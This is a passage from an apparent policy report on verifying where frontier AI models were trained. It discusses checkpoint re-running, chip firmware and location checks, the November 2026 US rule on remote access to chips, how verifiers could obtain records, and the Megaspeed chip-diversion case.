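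### From the model back to the chips in Johor

From a successful check, the verifier would learn how much data the developer used and therefore how much computing the training took. In the example, the verifier could replace the estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a figure accurate to within a few percent. The mismatch might then disappear. If it remained, the verifier could rule out an error in the estimate as the cause.

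However, it would not show where the training took place. If a developer trained on undeclared chips in China and its only false statement was that some of the chips were in Johor, its transcript would still be genuine and every segment would pass.

Shavit proposes making this link with special firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The firmware would pause the chip at random moments and hash the part of the model in its memory. The chip would store the hash, or sign it and send it to a trusted server. An inspector could later read the chip's serial number and check that its hashes belong to the model's transcript.

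If each Johor chip recorded a snapshot every ten days, as in Shavit's examples, it would record about nine during the rental. If an inspector picked 29 of the 5,000 chips at random and all had matching snapshots, the verifier could be 95% confident that at least 90% of the cluster had worked on the model. But the firmware that would record these snapshots is still a proposal. Shavit also accepts that a skilled owner with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its protections, so inspectors would have to look for physical tampering.

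Until such firmware exists, timing can provide a weaker link. The Johor chips supposedly supplied about 45% of the computing. If the provider's records show that the cluster was down for a day, the checkpoints the developer committed to around that time should show training slowing by nearly half. A dishonest developer could slow its hidden chips to match, but it would have to do so that same day, before it knew what the verifier would check.

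### Hardware clues in the released weights

If a developer releases a model's weights, a verifier can check them for clues about which chips trained it, without anyone's cooperation. The simplest clue is the number format. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, added support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, and its successor, Blackwell, added 4-bit ones. A model released in a 4-bit format may therefore have been trained on Blackwell chips, but this is weak evidence because developers often convert a finished model to a smaller format to make it cheaper to run.

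A stronger method appeared in November 2026. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports traces of Blackwell in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper.

The method relies on how chips generate a model's random starting weights. A chip splits this job among many threads, small streams of work that run side by side, and the number of threads can depend on the type of chip. The same seed can therefore give different starting weights on Hopper and Blackwell. Traces of the starting weights remain after training. Unemployment Labs recovered these traces and searched for the seed and thread count that best reproduced them. It confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

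The finding concerns how the starting weights were created, which is a tiny part of the work. A developer could create them on one machine and train on thousands of others, so Unemployment Labs treats the result as evidence, but not proof, of training on Blackwell. Owen (2026) points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the result depends on the inferred number of threads and that the researchers ruled out an AMD chip for only one model.

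This could still contradict a developer's account. If the developer in the example had only Hopper chips in China and claimed to have rented only H100s, a Blackwell fingerprint would mean the developer had left out some hardware. But rented Blackwells in Malaysia and smuggled ones in China would leave the same fingerprint, and no known feature of a model's weights reveals the country where it was trained.

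Other numerical fingerprints require access to the chip while it is running. Monfared and colleagues found that small rounding differences can identify a model of chip, but not an individual one. Software affects the result too. In one such test reported in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Nvidia's RTX 4000 Ada gave different fingerprints under two software versions, while its A40 and RTX 3090 Ti gave the same one. To use these differences, a verifier needs to know which software the developer ran.

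### Checking without exposing the model

Under the procedure, a developer hands over its data, code and weights, which may be worth billions of dollars and which a rival government would want. There are three main ways to protect them.

The most practical option is the trusted cluster Shavit proposes. Both sides would inspect a set of chips with no outside connection. The developer would first give the verifier only hashes of its files, then load the files themselves into the cluster and run the agreed checks there. The verifier would learn whether the hashes matched and the segments passed. This could use existing chips and software, but both sides would have to trust the machines, and the cluster would have to be large enough to re-run parts of a frontier model.

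Secure hardware could do the checking during training. Some chips, including the H100, can run programs in a protected mode and sign a statement about what they are running. A signed statement that includes a checkpoint's hash could link the model to a particular chip, much as Shavit's firmware would. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying outsourced training, calls this efficient but incomplete protection, because researchers have found ways to attack AI work inside such hardware. The developer also has to turn on the protected mode before the run.

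Zero-knowledge proofs are the least mature. They use cryptography to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Existing systems cover only parts of the problem:

- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves individual training steps, but only for a small set of adapted weights such as those in LoRA.
- *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how a committed checkpoint performs on an evaluation that the auditor chooses, which is much less than proving the whole of its training.

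In 2023, Choi and colleagues judged cryptographic proofs of complete training runs too slow to be practical, and neither newer system solves this problem for pretraining. Even a perfect proof would not show where the training took place, because the mathematics is the same on any chip.

### If nobody recorded anything at the time

Most developers making a rental claim today will not have sent hashes to anyone, but they may still have much of the transcript, including the checkpoints. The verifier can re-run segments between checkpoints and test whether the model had just learned the data listed in the transcript.

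The evidence is weaker because the developer could have built the transcript afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers have forged training logs that passed an earlier re-running test, with less work than honest training takes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests further conditions that an honest run should meet, such as checkpoints improving at the rate known scaling laws predict, and a forger would have to satisfy all of them at once.

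Copies held by someone else are the most useful. If the developer backed up its checkpoints with the Singapore provider, the storage log may show when each file arrived and how large it was. The size should fit the model. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each, for example, take up two terabytes. Files of the right size arriving throughout July, August and September would connect the Johor rental to this model much better than an invoice could. The developer could have copied the files there from China, so the verifier should also check whether the provider's network records show that much data coming in.

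If the checkpoints are gone too, re-running is impossible. Old power readings might show that the cluster trained something, if a fast enough meter recorded them and somebody kept them. The released weights might show that the developer used a type of chip it did not mention. Otherwise, the link between the cluster and the model would depend on matching dates, matching amounts of computing and the word of the people who did the work.

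## Who can obtain the records

The records that would confirm the Johor rental are spread across at least three countries. The provider is a Singapore company, the customer is the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese developer, and the chips probably came from an American seller. Each government can compel some of these companies to produce records, but none has a general duty to pass them to an international verifier.

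| Record | Holder | Can the developer supply it? | Government best placed to compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation record for the whole cluster | Provider | Only the part about its own subsidiary | Singapore, or Malaysia if the logs are there |
| Contracts and ownership filings | Provider, subsidiary and company registries | Mostly | Malaysia for the subsidiary, Singapore for the provider |
| Bank records | Both companies' banks | Its own payments, but not what the provider did with the money | The country where each bank operates |
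| Seller's delivery list | Chip or server seller | No | The United States, if the seller is American |
| Electricity readings | Landlord and electricity company | No | Malaysia |

A willing developer can release the provider from confidentiality and hand over its own invoices and payment records. But to show that nobody else had the same 5,000 chips, the verifier needs records about the provider's other customers, who have not agreed to disclosure.

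### The US position before November 2026

The United States has the most leverage over these companies because their businesses depend on American chips, but until recently its export rules produced no records of rentals. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to those rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley traces the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a foreigner who used a program on an American server without downloading any code had not received an export.

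BIS was much stricter about shipping the chips themselves. Its licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad dates from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). The seller of the Johor chips would therefore have records of the shipment to the Singapore provider. The provider's later rental to a Chinese developer was not an export, so it created no export file.

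In January 2024, the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, proposed a customer-identification rule that would have covered some rentals directly. American cloud providers would have had to check customers' identities and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks rest on an order he signed in 2021, but no final rule appears to have followed. Even a finished rule might not have covered the example, because the provider is from Singapore and may not be reselling an American company's service.

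### The rule of 19 November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under its main addition to the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to certain customers.

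Those customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, which includes China. The data centre can be anywhere. The developer's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur would count as Chinese regardless of how many Malaysian directors it had. Indirect access also counts, so the provider would still need a licence if the developer went through a reseller.

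In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A seller that ships 5,000 chips to a new provider without asking who will use them is therefore taking a legal risk. The rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

Computing power counts as "significant" above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. So a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings.

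A licence may become necessary long after the chips have arrived. If a provider installs 5,000 chips for a Malaysian bank and leases them to a Chinese developer a year later, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. It cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into foreign-made equipment. Export rules often disregard a small proportion of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster notes that this allowance does not apply here.

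Data centres that already served such customers can continue only if they get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case, so a Chinese developer may still be able to rent a large cluster legally.

The second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Chips for companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports them. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

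This second part may help a verifier more than the first. The licences and reports should give the US government records of most lawful new deliveries of advanced chips to the five countries, whoever rents the chips and however small the order. These records could show whether a provider in Johor received enough chips to support the rentals it claims. They won't cover smuggled chips or the many chips that arrived before the rule.

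### What companies must keep

The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, including Part 762, on recordkeeping. Part 762 has long required companies to keep contracts, invoices, correspondence and other documents about a controlled transaction for five years, and to produce them if BIS asks. In principle, this also applies to companies abroad.

Section 744.24 extends the record-keeping duty to more transactions. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese developer above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips. The provider then probably has to keep the customer contract and the ownership checks as records of a controlled transaction.

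Access to allocation records is less certain, because providers create them to run their business rather than to document an export. BIS could remove this uncertainty by requiring the records as a condition of each licence. It already requires customer screening as a condition of licences for certain chips going to China, and according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the screening must look particularly for links to foreign militaries.

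The application in a licence file describes what a company intends to do, so the file could show permission to rent out 5,000 chips when the provider installed only 3,000. The verifier would still need the allocation record to find out what happened.

### What the threshold leaves unrecorded

The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. In 90 days at 35% utilisation, they could perform:

760 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

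That is about 7% of the training run in the example, but a cluster just under the threshold could still have trained DeepSeek's V3, a leading open model when it came out in December 2024, in less than five months. V3 used 37 billion parameters on each token and 14.8 trillion tokens of data, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Two features of the threshold let a customer get more computing without a licence. TPP measures speed regardless of how long the chips run, so the same 760 chips could supply more than 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. TPP also doesn't rise when a chip runs faster with shorter numbers, so training with 8-bit numbers could nearly double the work.

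With newer hardware, very little equipment fits under the limit. If one B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the threshold is about 300 B200s. Four of the 72-chip racks in ByteDance's plan with Aolani Cloud would fall below it, and adding a fifth would exceed it.

A developer could also rent from several unconnected data centres. Seven rentals of 750 H100s would supply more than the 5,000 chips missing in the example, with no single site over the limit. Training one model across all seven would require connections that might make them "linked". But the developer could run experiments or answer users' requests at the separate sites, which would free its chips in China for the training run. The rentals would then be the real explanation for the mismatch, but there would be no licence that the verifier could use to confirm it.

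Larger rentals can also escape the files:

- The rental ended before the rule took effect, as it did in the example.
- The provider says the chips run a commercial recommender system, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media app. BIS exempts these systems because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. ByteDance runs very large ones, and the same chips might also train language models.
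- The customer hides its parent well enough that neither the seller nor the provider knows a licence is necessary.
- The chips are in the United States. The rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it does not appear to reach a Chinese company that rents from Oracle in an American data centre.

### How sellers, Nvidia and China reacted

Before the rule came out, Nvidia had set its cloud partners the 51% quota that Downing reported. To enforce such a limit, Nvidia has to learn something about each partner's customers. It may therefore hold figures that would help a verifier, and the US government could demand them because Nvidia is an American company.

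Chip sellers then went much further and told neoclouds that they would supply no chips if any of the computing power would go to Chinese companies, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to CNBC. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises their account. The rule contains no such ban, since it allows rentals below the threshold and licensed ones above it. Sellers may have preferred to lose a few customers rather than risk misidentifying a customer's ultimate parent.

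Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia B300s went up for sale after the rule took effect, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia began looking for American customers, and B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. This suggests that some Chinese demand had disappeared from the open market, though the price drop could have other causes.

The resales will make some future checks harder, because a chip's delivery record may show a data centre that planned to serve a Chinese developer when the chip has gone to a different owner in another country. The verifier will also need the resale documents.

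China threatened countermeasures against the rule. Its Data Security Law of 2021 already bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the developer kept its copies of the rental contracts only in Beijing, it could truthfully say it was not free to hand them to American investigators.

### Arguments about the rule

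The main argument for the rule is consistency. A Chinese developer could train the same model on rented servers as on its own, but needed a licence only for its own. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the old one and says advanced models can support weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying China had exploited such loopholes for years.

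The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. It also advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up the chips at linked sites, which could determine whether a provider with many small data centres needs a licence. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that Commerce relied on a 2018 law to skip the usual notice and comment before issuing the rule.

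Data-centre operators have another reason to feel aggrieved. In May 2026, BIS told genuine data-centre operators that its new guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they already had, until further notice, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. Less than six months later, operators with large Chinese customers had 90 days to get a licence.

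The choice of countries is also open to question. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence of diversion. The objection is fair for Brazil, which rarely appears in reports of Chinese companies renting chips. It is weaker for Malaysia, whose server trade records with China show a gap of about $3 billion.

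Who wrote the rule is also disputed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule's legal force is the same either way, but BIS has to interpret the vague parts and process the licences.

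### Better records or better-hidden rentals

The rule should improve the records of rentals that continue openly. A provider that applies for a licence must identify the ultimate parent, often the hardest link to prove later. The US government then has a dated copy that neither the provider nor the developer can secretly change.

However, the sellers' response gives providers a strong reason to hide Chinese customers. Under Nvidia's limit, a neocloud could admit that 40% of its business was Chinese and still buy chips, but under the sellers' condition it could lose its whole supply by admitting to one Chinese customer. The provider might instead accept a customer with a Malaysian name and ask no more questions.

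Some demand may also move to smuggled chips. Even before the rule, Downing reported black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. If a developer that would have rented in Johor buys smuggled chips for use at home instead, the rule will have replaced a legal rental with hardware that may go undeclared.

If hidden rentals become common, a missing licence will be weak evidence against a claim that compute was rented. A missing provider record is likewise weak evidence when many genuine rentals leave no record.

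A developer that rented without a licence will be reluctant to say so. Admitting the rental could clear it of hiding chips in China, but would expose the provider to US penalties and might end the developer's access to foreign chips. A developer with hidden chips would also stay silent, so the verifier would learn little from a refusal to explain.

The same problem affects rentals that ended before the rule. If BIS maintains that some of them were illegal, a provider may be reluctant to look for its old records. The rule could therefore make genuine rentals harder to prove for models released in 2026. It is more likely to help with models trained from 2027 onwards, provided BIS grants enough licences for lawful renting to continue, which nobody could know in early December 2026.

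### The Remote Access Security Act

Under the new rule, BIS controls rentals by regulating the export or transfer of the chips, taking the future customer into account. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate remote use directly. That power could matter for chips that reached Malaysia years ago, because a provider might argue in court that continuing to serve an existing customer does not transfer anything.

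In mid-November the bill was still pending in the Senate. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as sponsors and cosponsors of the Senate version. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

The law firm Crowell & Moring expected the bill to increase scrutiny of cloud companies with foreign customers. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) advises these companies to prepare for stricter customer checks and documents on individual transactions, the kind a verifier needs. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, warns that attempts to close the loopholes could unintentionally stifle AI innovation.

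A law would also be harder to abandon than a rule. The November rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide system of chip licences that the US government never enforced. If a later administration treated section 744.24 the same way, there would be no new licence files.

### What host states can demand

Malaysia is best placed to obtain the records in the example because the chips, the building and the electricity supply are there. Since July 2025 its trade ministry has required a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. The permit system can help show whether chips left Johor, but it does not cover a customer who logs in from China while the chips stay there.

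Other Malaysian laws apply more directly to the rental. Malaysia has licensed cloud providers since 2022 under its Communications and Multimedia Act, which lets the regulator order people to supply information relevant to its work. It is unclear whether that work includes tracing a foreign AI developer's rentals. Companies must also report their beneficial owners to the national registry. This requirement would cover the subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, but the filing might not name the developer in China.

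Singapore could obtain records from the provider, which is a Singapore company. Singapore requires companies to keep a register of the people and companies that control them, and to file it with a government registry that is open to law enforcement but not to the public. The register would have helped with the developer whose engineers flew to Malaysia, since that developer first rented through a Singapore subsidiary. Singapore's police can also order a company to produce documents, but only when investigating a suspected crime, and renting out computing power is not a crime.

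One example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the US government's account. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead the company. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

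US officials could ask Nvidia for records directly, but they worked with local police to inspect a company in Singapore. Both countries also had a possible crime to investigate. A verifier checking an apparently legal rental would have neither the help of local police nor a possible crime to investigate.

Indonesia, where INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips, has broader powers on paper. A 2020 ministerial regulation requires private operators of electronic systems, including cloud providers, to give the authorities access to their systems and data for supervision or law enforcement. Indonesia could probably use the regulation to ask who rented a cluster.

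Host governments have mixed incentives to use these powers. BIS says it may impose import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia might investigate rentals more carefully to avoid these penalties, but it might also hesitate for fear that finding a large unlicensed cluster would prove the American case against it.

### Getting records to an international verifier

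An international verifier has none of these powers. The US government keeps its licence files, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 protects them from public disclosure unless the commerce secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Singapore's register of controllers is for its own authorities.

Governments can ask one another for evidence through mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure for criminal cases. Malaysia and Singapore both have laws for this, but they generally refuse a request if the conduct would not be a crime under their own law, and the request must normally come from another state. An inspectorate checking whether a lawful rental took place meets neither condition.

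A government could volunteer its records, but the verifier would see only what that government chose to share. The United States might pass on evidence that one Chinese developer's claimed rental was false and withhold a licence showing that another's was real. China would have good reason to reject conclusions based on such selective evidence.

An agreement could solve much of this by making access an obligation. One possible clause is:

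> Each party shall require anyone who supplies AI computing power from its territory to keep, for five years, the contract, ownership file and allocation record of every customer that uses more than 500,000 H100-equivalent chip-hours in any 90 days. The party shall ensure that the verifier receives these records within 30 days of asking for them, together with the related delivery, payment and electricity records and the allocations of the cluster's other customers. Commercial secrecy and national confidentiality laws shall not be grounds for refusal. The verifier shall use the records only to check declarations under this agreement.

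The figure of 500,000 chip-hours is illustrative. It equals about 230 H100s running for 90 days, less than a third of the US threshold, and also covers a larger cluster used for only a few weeks. "Anyone who supplies" includes resellers. The verifier could replace other customers' names with codes, since it only needs to know that their allocations don't overlap with the developer's.

A treaty binds states, so each party would also have to pass laws that bind its companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to do this and gives inspectors the right to examine records they consider relevant to their work. China would need to authorise transfers of records under its Data Security Law, and the United States would need a standing decision to release export files.

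The last sentence of the clause would be the hardest to negotiate, because the United States would have to accept that an inspectorate knew of violations of US law and did not report them. But it would let a developer prove an unlicensed rental without giving evidence to American prosecutors, which would make honest explanations more likely. Without that protection, developers that broke the US rule would have the same reason to stay silent as those with hidden chips.

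The clause also has no effect if the host state has not joined the agreement. For those rentals, the agreement could count rented chips towards explaining a mismatch only if the developer's own state delivered the records. A Chinese developer could still rent in a country outside the agreement, but it would need to secure the provider's cooperation in the contract before training began.

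## Finding out where the chips are

In the example, the records place 5,000 H100s in one building in Johor. An inspector can visit the building, or the chips can respond to signals that show roughly how far away they are. Finding the chips there would show that they aren't in China, but it wouldn't rule out another 5,000 hidden in China. The verifier therefore has to search in both countries.

### Checking serial numbers on site

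The inspector compares the provider's allocation record, which should list serial numbers, with the chips in the racks. Checking a random sample is enough. As with re-running segments of training, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 10% are missing. If only 50 of the 5,000 chips were missing, the inspector would need to check about 290. The inspector has to choose the sample on the spot, so that nobody can fill only those racks beforehand.

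Someone could move a printed label to another chip or alter the software that displays the chip's identifying number. The H100 offers better proof of identity because each one holds a secret key that Nvidia can vouch for. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate.

A visit shows only which chips are on site that day. The example's rental ended on 28 September, so chips that an inspector finds in December may have arrived in October. An empty hall would not disprove the rental either, since many owners resold chips after the US rule of November 2026. The verifier also needs the seller's delivery list to work out whether the chips were there in the summer.

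Chips can also leave after passing an inspection. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the smuggled chips that DeepSeek allegedly used had passed an inspection in data centres abroad before smugglers dismantled the servers. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had received no tips about such "phantom datacenters". Unannounced repeat visits would make this much riskier for smugglers.

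### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification can replace some of those visits. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so every 100 km between server and chip adds about 1 ms to the round trip. This gives an upper limit:

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × (round-trip time in ms − shortest possible signing time in ms)

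Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 5 ms after sending a request, not counting the time the chip took to sign it. The chip is then within 500 km, an area that includes Johor, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. It can't be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is roughly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 ms.

The owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow reply therefore proves little, since the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. Cables also follow indirect routes, which makes a chip seem farther away than it is. More servers would narrow the area, but not to a single building. To fake a nearby location, the owner would have to extract the secret key and answer from another device close to the server, or tamper with the server.

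Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. It would work first on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was still looking at options for older generations such as the H100. An optional tool helps an honest provider prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on export-controlled AI chips. It would also have required exporters to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors.

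Location checks would help with the worked example only if the chips had been responding to signals during the summer and someone had kept the signed responses. The checks also can't find a hidden chip that never responds. But if a seller delivered 5,000 chips to Malaysia and 2,000 of them stopped responding, the verifier would know which serial numbers to ask about.

### The Megaspeed case

American and Singapore authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider. Despite customs research, repeated inspections and a criminal inquiry, nobody has publicly established where all its chips are.

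Megaspeed was once part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming group, which sold it in 2023. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, says Megaspeed passed through a British Virgin Islands company to a Singaporean owner that November. Four days later it became an official Nvidia cloud partner. It ended the year with just $5.7 million in cash.

By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Malaysia and Indonesia. According to customs data, this included about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, among others. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company financed by an Alibaba subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

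Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI. That left 50,000 unaccounted for. The count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was also 50,000 too low, according to later Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two discrepancies may concern the same chips.

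Chips can be missing from an inventory for innocent reasons. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025. If Nvidia's inspectors counted before these chips arrived, the shipment could explain about a third of the gap. Other chips may have been in storage. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had located the missing hardware in additional warehouses, but gave no number, as Stanciuc notes. It had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of these denied holding any Megaspeed equipment.

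Electricity gives another rough check. At the H100's 1,453 watts each, 136,000 chips would need almost 200 megawatts, and Blackwells draw more. One landlord, Bain Capital's data-centre company BDC, had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed, enough for about 47,000 H100s. Even with that capacity, Megaspeed would have needed at least 130 megawatts elsewhere to run everything it had imported, though chips stored in a warehouse would need almost no power. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026), BDC told lenders in February 2026 that it had given all 68.4 megawatts to another customer.

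The November imports are also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's account. The chipmaker says it cut off Megaspeed's supply completely in June 2025, though Commerce later let it send parts and replacements. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald report, a fleet of 136,000 chips would need about 600 replacements a year. The November shipment was nearly 30 times that, although some of it may have been stock that a server maker had sold before the ban.

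Investigators suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Singapore's authorities suspect that servers declared for Malaysia went on to other destinations, according to The Korea Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left firm in August 2025* (2026). If Megaspeed is really Chinese, it would also have needed licences for the chips it kept in Malaysia. Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, but C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

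The Commerce Department paused its inquiry into Megaspeed at the Justice Department's request, and nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with Commerce that it was leading a criminal investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

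Later that month, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules and should expect a refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the decision cites a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any took place. Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* reports that Malaysia then urged data centres to cut links with the seven companies.

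Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It told reporters that its business was "legitimate and lawful" and that recent media claims were "not supported by verifiable evidence", according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left company in August 2025* (2026). It has hired outside lawyers to review its compliance with US export law. Bloomberg's 2025 investigation found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

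Import records alone would be a poor test of a developer's claim to have rented from a company like this. They would show that the provider had bought plenty of chips, but the developer could have rented only those that were installed and running. The provider could also have rented some chips to Chinese customers and sent others to China. The 50,000 chips unaccounted for are ten times as many as would be needed in the worked example.

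### Where chips in China come from

In China, the verifier is looking for chips missing from the declaration. They could have come from four sources, which leave different records.

| Source | Scale | Records a verifier could use |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases before the controls | About 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s alone | Nvidia's sales, customs entries, buyers' accounts |
| Licensed imports since January 2026 | Permission for perhaps a million chips | Licence files, laboratory tests, lists of remote users |
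| Chinese-made accelerators | Under 4% of Nvidia's computing power from Huawei in 2026 | Records of chip factories and buyers in China |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025 | Indictments, resale contracts, missing serial numbers abroad |

The US introduced its controls in stages, so the older stockpiles contain several kinds of chip. Companies in China could buy the A100 until October 2022, weakened versions of the A100 and H100 for another year, and then the H20 until April 2025. All these purchases were legal, and Nvidia should know who first bought the chips, though it may not know who has them now.

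Under its January 2026 policy, BIS considers exports of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of normally refusing them (Federal Register, 2026). For any product, the maker can't ship more than half as much to China as it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the applicant must list remote users in China and seven other places. A verifier with access to these files could compare them with China's declaration.

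BIS still normally refuses licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese developer had a better chance of getting H200s for its data centre in Beijing than for its own servers in Johor.

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the policy could permit exports of up to a million chips. Imports may be much lower, because the Chinese government also has to let them in. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted them.

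Chinese-made accelerators never cross a border, so foreign records are little help in finding them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If it used only Chinese-made memory, Huawei might stay at around 1% through 2028. Factory capacity is less of an obstacle, since SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, would be able to make enough of the processors themselves. Even a small percentage is a lot of hardware compared with one developer's shortfall. King put worldwide sales from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, 1% of which would be 200,000.

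### Estimates of smuggling

Researchers estimate the number of smuggled chips from sellers they have found in China, from shipments that went missing abroad, or from both, because no one can count the chips directly.

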